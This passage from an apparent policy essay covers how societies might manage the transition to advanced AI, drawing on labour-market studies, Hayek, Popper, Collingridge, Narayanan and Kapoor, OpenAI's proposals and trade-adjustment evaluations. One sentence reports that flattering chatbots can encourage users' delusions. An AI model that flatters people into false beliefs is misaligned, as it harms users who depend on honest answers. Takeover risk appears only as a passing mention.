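MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI able to do a century's research could also solve some of the resulting problems. They see little point in people searching harder for new drugs now if AI will soon do it far better, and they think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait. But they give several reasons why other problems can't be left for later AI to solve.

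Some dangers may arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and more advanced AI would not help if the same group controlled it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count new weapons, AI takeover and damage to public reasoning among these dangers.

Other opportunities to act expire. Governments are now setting precedents for autonomous weapons and the use of outer space, and the last major space agreement has been in force for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn about a subject before making decisions about it. Rivals may also be willing to share power only while neither knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

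MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the treatment of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences. If companies created huge numbers of them before anyone had decided what protection they deserved, the law might treat them as property by default.

Their list supports a fairly narrow kind of management. It contains little about helping an accountant find a new career, and a government could follow all of it without intervening in most people's working lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not arguing that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

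Governments that act early know the least about what they are regulating. In trying to prevent lasting mistakes, they may make one themselves, for example by giving legal rights to digital minds that turn out to have no experiences, or denying them to minds that do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest reducing this risk with agreements that expire or that take effect only after a defined event, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A temporary ban on sending probes beyond the Solar System would leave more options open than either a permanent ban or a race. But some decisions are hard to leave open. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it very important who is in power when the technology arrives, and that can't be decided provisionally in the same way.

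### Disorder and the other dangers of AI

A government coping with mass unemployment has less attention and public trust for anything else, and it may have to deal with AI-designed weapons or negotiate a treaty at the same time. On this argument, managing adjustment matters beyond the welfare of the people adjusting, because a disorderly transition would weaken the institutions that everyone relies on for protection.

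Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in general. They expect rapid change to weaken old agreements and make long-range planning harder. Legislatures may pass bad rules in a hurry or find that good ones no longer fit the circumstances. International cooperation would suffer more, because its institutions are already weaker and usually take years or decades to develop new rules.

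The argument also depends on economic disruption doing political damage, and globalisation provides some evidence that it can. In *The Next Great Transformation Needs a Great Transition*, Weston applies Polanyi's ideas to AI and cites research by David Autor and colleagues finding that import competition contributed to political polarisation in the US. He argues that governments relied on overall economic gains and offered the losers slow, partial help. Such compensation, he writes, "is not transition. It is apology." The research shows that economic shocks can change politics, but not that they leave a country less able to handle an unrelated danger.

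A perfectly smooth transition to advanced AI might not give anyone enough reason to reform anything. Some of the most useful institutions came out of disorder, and most of the plans that Weyl and colleagues cite to show the value of deliberate planning followed a crisis. Forty-four countries built a new international financial system at Bretton Woods after a depression and during a world war. The US created the research agency behind the internet's predecessor after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Taiwan developed its methods of online consultation after protesters occupied its parliament for three weeks.

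This is a serious objection, but it doesn't make disorder a good strategy. Bretton Woods came out of terrible suffering, and a list of institutions that emerged from crises omits the countries whose crises only made things worse. The examples do show that preventing all disruption would be the wrong aim. It would be more useful to keep disruption small enough for institutions to survive and learn from.

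### Wanting both speed and continuity

Bostrom and colleagues include "expeditious progress" among the qualities they look for in AI policy, and part of this is making useful products available promptly. They don't conclude that AI should arrive slowly. People alive today can enjoy only the benefits that come within their lifetimes. If superintelligence led to treatments for ageing, a delay of some years could decide whether a particular person died of old age.

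They also want "non-turbulence", meaning that political systems keep order, adapt successfully and soften the social disruption. A related aim, continuity, is meant to keep society stable enough for people to make agreements and maintain safety nets before they know who will gain from AI. It is also meant to keep wealth and power from becoming concentrated or changing hands unnecessarily.

These aims seem incompatible if slowing AI is the only way to reduce disruption. But Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able to act unusually fast, even changing constitutions quickly and imposing global arrangements in much less time than a treaty normally takes. In the lag model, they want a high *r* and a low unadjusted share, which requires a very high *k*.

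Speeding up institutions that much also has dangers. A constitution that a government can change quickly gives people less protection from that government. Bostrom and colleagues warn that rapid change could undermine consent, participation and accountability. Continuity also favours people who are already doing well. They note in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average, leaving aside the damage from the upheaval.

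They identify the direction in which superintelligence should shift people's existing priorities, whatever those are, but don't say what the resulting priorities should be. So they don't say how much speed a society should give up for how much continuity. Someone who strongly values stability and someone who wants new medicines quickly can both accept their list and still disagree about nearly every policy.

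### Young workers as an early test

If disruption is already outrunning adjustment, people looking for their first jobs are a good group to check for it. They have little of the experience that AI can't replace, and it is easier for a firm not to hire them than to dismiss existing staff. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

The most worrying figures come from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), in which they extended the data, found that by June 2026 employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among workers of similar age in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.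 Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about attributing the gap to AI. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before AI was in wide use, and their sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. They find no widespread displacement across the economy.

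Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a US household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high for the summer. It had also not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

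Both findings could be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a shop manager adds to the employment gap in programming but isn't unemployed. In that case people are adjusting, though perhaps by taking jobs they like less or that pay worse, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure.

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending as well, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is not significantly different from that at other firms. Young people may be getting fewer jobs partly because current employees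 are staying in theirs.

These studies suggest that some occupations are becoming harder to enter, with AI as a plausible but unproven cause. They don't show that disruption has outpaced adjustment across the American or French economy. The effect may grow, since the French firms that Genre and Parpais describe expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. If it does, a government that tracks only layoffs and total employment could miss the problem for years, because people who never get a first job in their field don't appear in either figure.

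## The objection that adjustment cannot be planned

Sceptics doubt that anyone can manage the adjustment to AI, even if there is a convincing case for doing so. They argue that planners lack the knowledge they would need, that planners can't see a technology's effects until those effects are hard to change, and that law and administration move more slowly than AI.

### Knowledge that no planner has

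In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the classic argument that a central authority lacks the knowledge to run an economy. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as knowing that a machine is idle or that a ship is about to sail half-empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people, and officials can't collect it as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter to the decision. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

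Translators in China have adjusted much as Hayek would have expected. When pay for written translation fell, beginners could tell that the trade had less room for them, even if they didn't know why. Anna moved her company into medical translation without a ministry telling her to. But an eighteen-year-old choosing a degree needs to know what translators will earn in five years, and today's pay is a poor guide to that. Prices can't convey this knowledge from scattered individuals, because none of them has it.

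In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture, Hayek went further and argued that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown. People often can't list their own skills for a government agency, and they learn which ones are valuable only when somebody offers to pay for them. If anyone could predict the results, competing would be pointless, like holding a contest whose winner everyone already knew. Some of the jobs displaced workers will take may not exist yet, so no retraining plan can include them.

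Powerful AI may not solve the planner's problem. In 1968 Hayek treated a computer containing everything that anyone knew as an unattainable ideal. AI developers can now see which tasks many people give their systems, but they see only what users choose to share, and they can't see jobs that nobody has invented. The people whose behaviour the planner wants to predict will also have AI, which may make them less predictable. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also reject the idea that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

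Hayek's argument still allows for some planning. His lecture *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974) accepted "pattern predictions", which describe the general shape of an outcome without its details. In a ball game, for example, someone who knows each player's skill still can't predict the result without other facts, such as how attentive each player is. Similarly, a government can't know how many compliance officers drug companies will hire in 2031, but it can reasonably expect beginners to suffer first wherever AI does the simple work. Hayek ended the lecture by comparing good policy to gardening, in which people improve the conditions for growth without designing each plant.

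He also accepted, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum income. He objected to protecting each group's accustomed standard of living, because an economy can't adapt if nobody's position is ever allowed to get worse. By that standard, a government could provide a basic income to anyone who loses work, but shouldn't promise to keep translators' pay at its 2020 level.

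Ignorance about the future also weakens the case for leaving everything to the market. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) argues that because the consequences of innovation are unpredictable, it is unclear whether competition to innovate serves the common good. Hayek's premises therefore cannot support opposing redistribution on the grounds that markets produce the best outcomes.

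### Failed schemes and small reforms

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott collected examples of what happens when governments ignore local knowledge. In one, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and other species that kept the soil healthy. In another, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages in the 1970s, where much of what they knew about farming their old land was useless.

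These examples are a warning against master plans for the age of AI, but Scott did not conclude that all planning fails. He thought the worst disasters also required excessive faith in scientific design, an authoritarian government, and a society too weak to resist. A retraining scheme that workers can refuse and voters can abolish is much less dangerous. Scott also chose his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often planning fails. Governments have standardised drinking water and vaccination very successfully. Scott thought big business could impose uniformity too. If thousands of schools adopt the same AI tutor from one company, they could lose local knowledge without any government planning it.

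The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known reply to the argument about knowledge. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian social engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal social engineering, which tackles the worst problems one at a time. Popper agreed that nobody can predict the course of history, partly because it depends on discoveries not yet made. But a reformer who introduces unemployment insurance doesn't need to predict history. If the scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can see what to fix. A utopian changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result.

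Piecemeal reform assumes that society survives its mistakes and can undo them. That assumption holds for a badly designed training course, but perhaps not for a weapon that escapes human control or a group that uses AI to seize a country. Governments may have to act on uncertain forecasts of such dangers because they won't get a second attempt.

### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions have by then arranged their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest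 in keeping it obstruct control.

The social effects of AI have been hard to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what 2026 would look like. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong even in direction, as he later conceded. One forecaster's record proves little by itself, though he was unusually good at predicting AI. AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage, also took most observers by surprise, while the widely expected manipulation of elections by AI had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

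There are also signs that change is becoming expensive. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American power, transport and communications networks are coming to depend on AI faster than anyone is making it safe. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. AI adds a further difficulty because it may replace the staff who could step in during a failure or go back to the old methods. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, while they are still affordable.

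Collingridge himself thought people could reduce the dilemma. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that still work tolerably after a mistake, and preventing a technology from becoming entrenched. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones, because a society can change small units separately. None of this requires predicting exactly what will go wrong. For example, a water company could keep manual controls and staff who practise using them, even if it didn't know how its AI might fail. Paying to maintain skills it might never need would use up some of the savings from AI.

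Anticipatory governance develops this idea by replacing a single forecast with several possible futures, continual monitoring, and reversible steps. For example, a government could publish translators' pay and job prospects every six months, and fund degrees whose first year also counts towards law or nursing. It would then have less need to predict correctly how many translators the country will need in 2031. Genus and Stirling discuss similar methods under the name of responsible innovation, in which anticipation means exploring possibilities rather than making predictions. They also report a common criticism that the public consultations often have little influence, while others make the important commitments elsewhere.

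Small-scale trials have limits too, because some effects become visible only after a technology has spread. One hospital can discover that an AI system misreads its scans, but not what will happen to radiologists' pay when every hospital uses the system. By the time that effect is visible, the system is hard to change, which is the problem Collingridge described.

### Corrections that take longer than AI's next generation

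Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results in time. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete grew about 180-fold in the two years from March 2024. At that rate, if a government took 18 months to notice a problem and change a rule, the new rule would apply to systems that could complete tasks about 50 times as long as the systems it had studied could. Popper's method would also become less reliable, because if several new generations of AI arrived during a trial, it would be hard to tell whether the reform had failed or the circumstances had changed.

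But some rules go out of date much faster than others. A requirement that a named person take responsibility for every court translation makes sense however well the machine translates. A rule that allowed machine translation only for simple documents, because machines make mistakes with difficult ones, would need constant revision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give similar warnings in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A law that classes all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk may treat software that reads scanned forms like software that rejects applicants. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions may discourage new kinds of human oversight.

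A government can also decide in advance how to respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that interrupt trading when prices move too sharply. Officials can take months to design such a rule, and it will still take effect within moments of a sharp price move. Unemployment benefits could similarly become more generous automatically when long-term unemployment passed a certain level. The government would have to choose the measure carefully, because unemployment figures miss people who settle for worse jobs.

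So piecemeal correction can still work during rapid progress in AI if rules concern outcomes and some responses are automatic. It works much less well when each decision needs a new law, such as which professions may use which tools. How often governments face such decisions depends on how fast people adopt new capabilities, and adoption can be much slower than improvement in the capabilities.

### AI as a normal technology

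Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They call AI a "normal technology", a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They divide the path from the laboratory to a changed society into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop AI methods, such as large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
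| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Costly errors in real use, and know-how that organisations never wrote down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Changes to the structure of firms, to laws and to social norms |

A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why innovation can be slow. The American company Epic found its tool accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades of gradually expanding road tests, because letting the cars learn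 by crashing would have been too dangerous.

Electrification illustrates slow diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners who just replaced steam power with electricity gained little. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

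Because of these delays, the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and harms come mostly when people use AI, so society would have many chances to intervene even if methods improved extremely quickly. They conclude that governments should worry less about how fast AI develops and more about how people use it. On this view, Hayek's scattered decision-makers protect society from sudden change, because each has to find a use for AI separately.

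### The theory against the evidence of 2026

The argument doesn't rely on slow progress in AI, so faster adoption could refute it, but better models alone can't. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. French firms that use it also do so mostly in a limited or experimental way. This fits the theory well, because many people have tried AI while most organisations have changed much less.

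Software is a harder case for the theory. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but apparently modest. Models have become far more capable since then, and about a year after the AI tools arrived at the Danish software company, some of its engineers had gone from writing code to checking it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that programmers can easily test code before anyone relies on it, which is impossible with a self-driving car. But the same may be true of much other office work, such as bookkeeping, so their theory gives accountants less reason than surgeons to expect slow change.

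Their prediction that AI would spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous is also in doubt. In 2025 they said they had seen no rapid adoption in such work, even without regulation. They acknowledged that regulators might act too late if adoption were fast enough, and called this a key thing to track. Pendleton and colleagues believe something like this is now happening in critical infrastructure. How serious it is depends on what the AI does. A power company that uses AI to forecast demand can return to its old method much more easily than one that lets AI run the grid.

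A more fundamental objection is that AI might remove the human delays altogether. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any human task, including managing other AIs, if companies pay enough people to record themselves doing it. AI might reorganise an office itself, which electric motors couldn't do for a factory. A new firm that relied on AI from the start would have no old habits to change and could take customers from firms that had them.

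This would speed up innovation and adoption, but some delays would remain. Patients in a drug trial don't respond to treatment any faster because AI designed the drug, and a court may still require a human signature. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 guide that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI itself, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But those limits are partly political. A government under pressure to speed up economic growth could choose to abolish the signature requirement and relax the rules for drug trials, leaving society less time to adjust.

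Change can also be slow on average but rapid in particular jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name translators and copywriters as exceptions who had already seen substantial job losses by 2025. If AI takes 30 years to transform the economy but five to transform translation, translators have five years to adjust. Even a long delay helps only if people use it to prepare. Regulators had many years to respond to social media but acted slowly, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm it causes.

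### Resilience and the missing quadrant

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani to launch STABL, a research organisation that studies how society can adapt to advanced AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Others treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three researchers take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, a position they consider neglected.

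They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They want to measure how close it is to automating AI research. They report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and much weaker results on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had produced. This result applies only to the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

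Kapoor and colleagues put more emphasis on reforming institutions than the 2025 essay does. Drug trials take years, which may stop AI from curing most diseases as quickly as some people hope. They see this as a reason to find out whether computer simulations could safely replace part of the testing. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers.

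On this view, adjustment depends more on deliberate reform than the slow-diffusion argument first suggested. The delays that protect people from sudden change also keep useful things from them, and someone has to decide which delays to shorten. Hayek's problem applies to that decision too, though it is easier to manage for drug trials, where regulators can test one change at a time and compare results, than for a whole labour market.

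Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Yet *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to making society more resilient to AI. Resilience could still be the most neglected defence in practice, since committing money doesn't by itself train people such as power-station operators, and most existing efforts remain untested.

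### Blueprints and what can replace them

The objection defeats detailed blueprints for adjustment. A government shouldn't fix ten years in advance how many translators will become nurses, design a national curriculum around today's AI tools, or promise every profession its present size and pay. These plans require knowledge that nobody has, and they would be hard to correct once thousands of people had built their careers around them. A plan to release AI capabilities in an order based on their predicted effects on society has a similar weakness. A general slowdown needs less forecasting, although nobody can know in advance which benefits it would delay.

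The objection does not rule out measures that remain useful when forecasts are wrong. An income guarantee helps people who lose their jobs, whichever jobs those turn out to be. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend other policies that they expect to help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and more technical expertise in government. Reforms can also have expiry dates, so that a legislature has to look at the evidence before renewing them. Even these measures need competent people to run them, and a government could waste a great deal of money on a flexible retraining scheme that doesn't help people find work.

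## Social measures and how well they have worked

For decades, governments have compensated and retrained workers displaced by trade and machinery, so these measures have a track record. Social measures for AI are still mostly proposals.

### Where a measure can act

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort the proposals by where they act in a chain of five steps from an AI capability to its effects. A developer builds the capability, and it becomes available to users. Somebody then uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on building or releasing AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance reduces the harmful use, defence reduces the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage after the initial harm.

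In one example, somebody uses AI to make fake recordings of a candidate. Voters believe them, so the election no longer reflects what voters want, and trust in elections falls. Avoidance means preventing this use of AI. A government can make election interference a crime, and social media platforms can check that each account belongs to a human. Punishment comes after the offence but counts as avoidance because the threat of it deters people. Defence means stopping people from believing the fakes that still appear, for example with campaigns that teach voters to be sceptical or cameras that record where a picture came from. If voters are misled all the same, an impartial investigation can restore some trust, and in extreme cases the authorities can hold the vote again.

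Societies can choose among these measures through a repeating cycle of three steps. They identify and forecast the risks, compare the benefits and drawbacks of possible responses, then put some into practice and measure whether they work. An electoral commission, for example, might count the fakes in circulation and test whether voters believe them, try labels on a sample of people, and check at the next election whether fewer voters were fooled. Any of the steps can go wrong. AI's part in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace. Action can also be slow even when a risk is well known, as with smoking, which societies took decades to act against after its dangers were widely understood.

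The cycle also depends on its forecasts, and many forecasts about AI and elections had turned out wrong by 2025. Remedies depend less on accurate forecasts. For example, a fair procedure for investigating a disputed election is useful no matter who interfered in the election.

Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation partly because restrictions get harder to enforce as AI becomes cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By the time of their paper, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government relying only on restrictions would have to police more and more small developers.

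The scheme can also describe job loss, although Bernardi and colleagues don't work through such a case.

| Kind of measure | Election manipulation | A translator whose employer switches to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Criminal penalties; checks that accounts belong to humans | Subsidies for keeping staff; taxes on automated labour |
| Defence | Records of where images came from; public awareness campaigns | Training for other work before the job goes |
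| Remedy | Investigations; a new vote | Income support; help with finding another job |

The approach fits job losses imperfectly because an employer who switches to AI isn't misusing it. Avoidance would also deny customers benefits such as cheaper translations, a drawback it doesn't have with election fraud. This may be why most proposals about jobs focus on remedies. Waiting for the damage is risky too. Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass discontent after a major disruption to employment could be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

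### Measuring readiness

A country also needs to know whether it could carry out such measures in time. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes assessing this under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poverty or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what a country can draw on immediately after a shock, including emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies for reducing the risk, such as training more security specialists.

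Assessors cannot observe these qualities directly, so they use indicators instead. For example, they might estimate a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from the number of people there with accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This measure is crude because many programmers know little about security.

A trial assessment used public data to examine Australia's readiness for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. It found that medical stockpiles and government agencies' cybersecurity could be improved. It could not determine whether Australia was ready overall, because nobody has defined adequate readiness and there were no comparable scores for other countries. Up-to-date information was also often hard to find.

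The framework doesn't yet cover employment or education. A version that did might record how many weeks pass before a dismissed worker receives any money, or how many fifty-year-olds who finish a retraining course find work in that field. Counting the available courses would be easier, but it could make a country with useless courses look well prepared.

### OpenAI's proposals

In April 2026, OpenAI published a much broader set of social measures in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. OpenAI calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to choose among them or challenge them. It would benefit from some of them, but their merits don't depend on who proposed them.

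The main proposal on income is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to every citizen. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents an annual dividend from oil revenue. OpenAI also wants unemployment benefits and other support to rise automatically when measures of job displacement pass set thresholds and to return to normal when conditions settle.

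Payroll taxes fund Social Security, the US pension system. If AI replaces paid workers, that revenue falls just as more people need help. In response, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI suggests higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns", and taxes related to automated labour. It also suggests incentives for companies that keep and train their workers.

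OpenAI proposes that employers and unions try a 32-hour week at full pay and make it permanent if productivity holds up. Employees would have a formal say in how their employer uses AI. People who lose their jobs to AI would get help moving into childcare, elder care, teaching and health care, where OpenAI expects human contact to remain central. This last proposal assumes that displaced workers will want these jobs and that the jobs will pay a decent wage.

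No government appears to have adopted any of the main proposals since April, but several resemble existing policies. Since 1970, US law has extended unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment passes certain levels. Alaska has paid its dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that the dividend didn't reduce overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend has usually been one or two thousand dollars a year, so the finding is weak evidence of what people would do with an income large enough to live on.

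The wealth fund has come closest to adoption. President Trump said in June that making the public a partner in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. By July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5% stake, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Altman reportedly first raised the idea with the administration in 2025, before the April paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

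Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a much larger share of AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes his bill to create a fund that would pay for dividends, housing and other public needs. Tom's Hardware reports that the fund would take 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies, and that Sanders's office valued it at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year.

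A 5% government stake in OpenAI would pay people far too little to live on. Investors valued the company at more than $850 billion, so the stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 per American. At the 5% annual return that Sanders's figures imply, each person would receive about $6 a year. Stakes in other AI companies would raise the total, but even the $1,000 dividend wouldn't replace a salary. A government stake also doesn't guarantee a dividend. According to an analysis in Fortune (2026), income from the US government's existing shareholdings returns to the government with no predefined use, and no rule would direct income from AI shares to people whose jobs or earnings AI had harmed.

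Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that employers in California may no longer dismiss or discipline people solely on the decision of an automated system. Employers who must already give advance notice of a mass layoff will also have to provide information about AI if it wholly or substantially caused the job losses. This could help officials see how AI is affecting employment, but it doesn't give laid-off workers any financial support.

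OpenAI has given 14 organisations a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in free use of its models, to develop policy ideas. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. A commission run with the American Enterprise Institute will link signs of disruption to policies governments could prepare beforehand. The projects last six months and will report in 2027.

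### Forty years of helping workers hurt by trade

The closest American precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress authorised in the Trade Act of 1974. It rests on much the same reasoning as many proposals about AI: trade benefits the economy as a whole but puts some people out of work, so the government should help them find new jobs.

A group of workers can get help only if someone files a petition on their behalf. The Labor Department then investigates whether foreign competition significantly contributed to the job losses. Under the 2002 rules, workers in an approved group could receive tuition for more than two years of training. If they trained full-time, they could also receive weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefit for up to about two years. Some workers aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job and receive up to half the difference in wages, to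 a maximum of $10,000 over two years.

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared participants with a statistically matched group of people who had claimed unemployment benefits but weren't eligible for TAA. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, report that participants did worse for the first two years, as expected, since many of them were in class. In the fourth year they worked about as many weeks as the comparison group but still earned about $3,300 less.

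A second comparison used only people who had exhausted their unemployment benefits. Participants worked about three weeks more than this group in the fourth year and earned about the same. This comparison probably overstates the programme's effect, because people who exhaust their benefits have had trouble finding work. The first comparison may understate it, because it includes people who found a job quickly and never needed retraining. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as bounds on the true effect.

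Even with the extra payments, participants had a lower total income over the four years than either comparison group. To make up the difference, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the main comparison group from the fifth year until retirement, or $757 a year more than those who had exhausted their benefits. The evaluation also found a net cost to society, but even a modest contribution to making free trade politically easier to achieve would have made the programme worthwhile. Help for people displaced by AI could have a similar benefit if it made the public more willing to accept a useful technology.

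Outcomes varied widely around the averages. By the fourth year, younger participants and those who took the training had mostly caught up, but older participants and those who received only income support had not. Just 37% of the trainees found a job in the field they had trained for, and those who did fared better than the rest.

The timing was also bad, because trainees finished their courses and looked for work during a severe recession, whereas most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it began. Four years may also be too short to judge a two-year course.

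Benjamin Hyman's later study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), followed workers for ten years and reached a more favourable conclusion. Some Labor Department investigators approved more petitions than others, and petitions were assigned to investigators almost at random. Whether similar groups of workers got help therefore depended partly on luck, which allowed a fairer comparison than matching people on their recorded characteristics. In data on about 300,000 workers, those whose petitions succeeded earned around $50,000 more in total over the ten years, partly because more of them were working. But their yearly earnings advantage shrank and had disappeared by the end of that period.

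Hyman's method better separates the programme's effect from the misfortunes of the people who use it. Matching may miss that someone who loses a job because a whole local industry is collapsing has worse prospects than another unemployed person of the same age and education. Both studies are consistent with retraining taking years to pay off. Hyman's result also suggests that the benefit may be temporary. If it lasts ten years, a worker of 55 gains until retirement, but a worker of 30 may need to retrain again.

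### Training, or help with finding a job

The US government's general employment services have been tested more rigorously, because researchers randomly assigned people to different levels of service. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues, in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), studied more than 35,000 people in 28 local areas, including dislocated workers and other adults looking for work. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. A second could also get individual help from staff, and a third could get that help and money for training.

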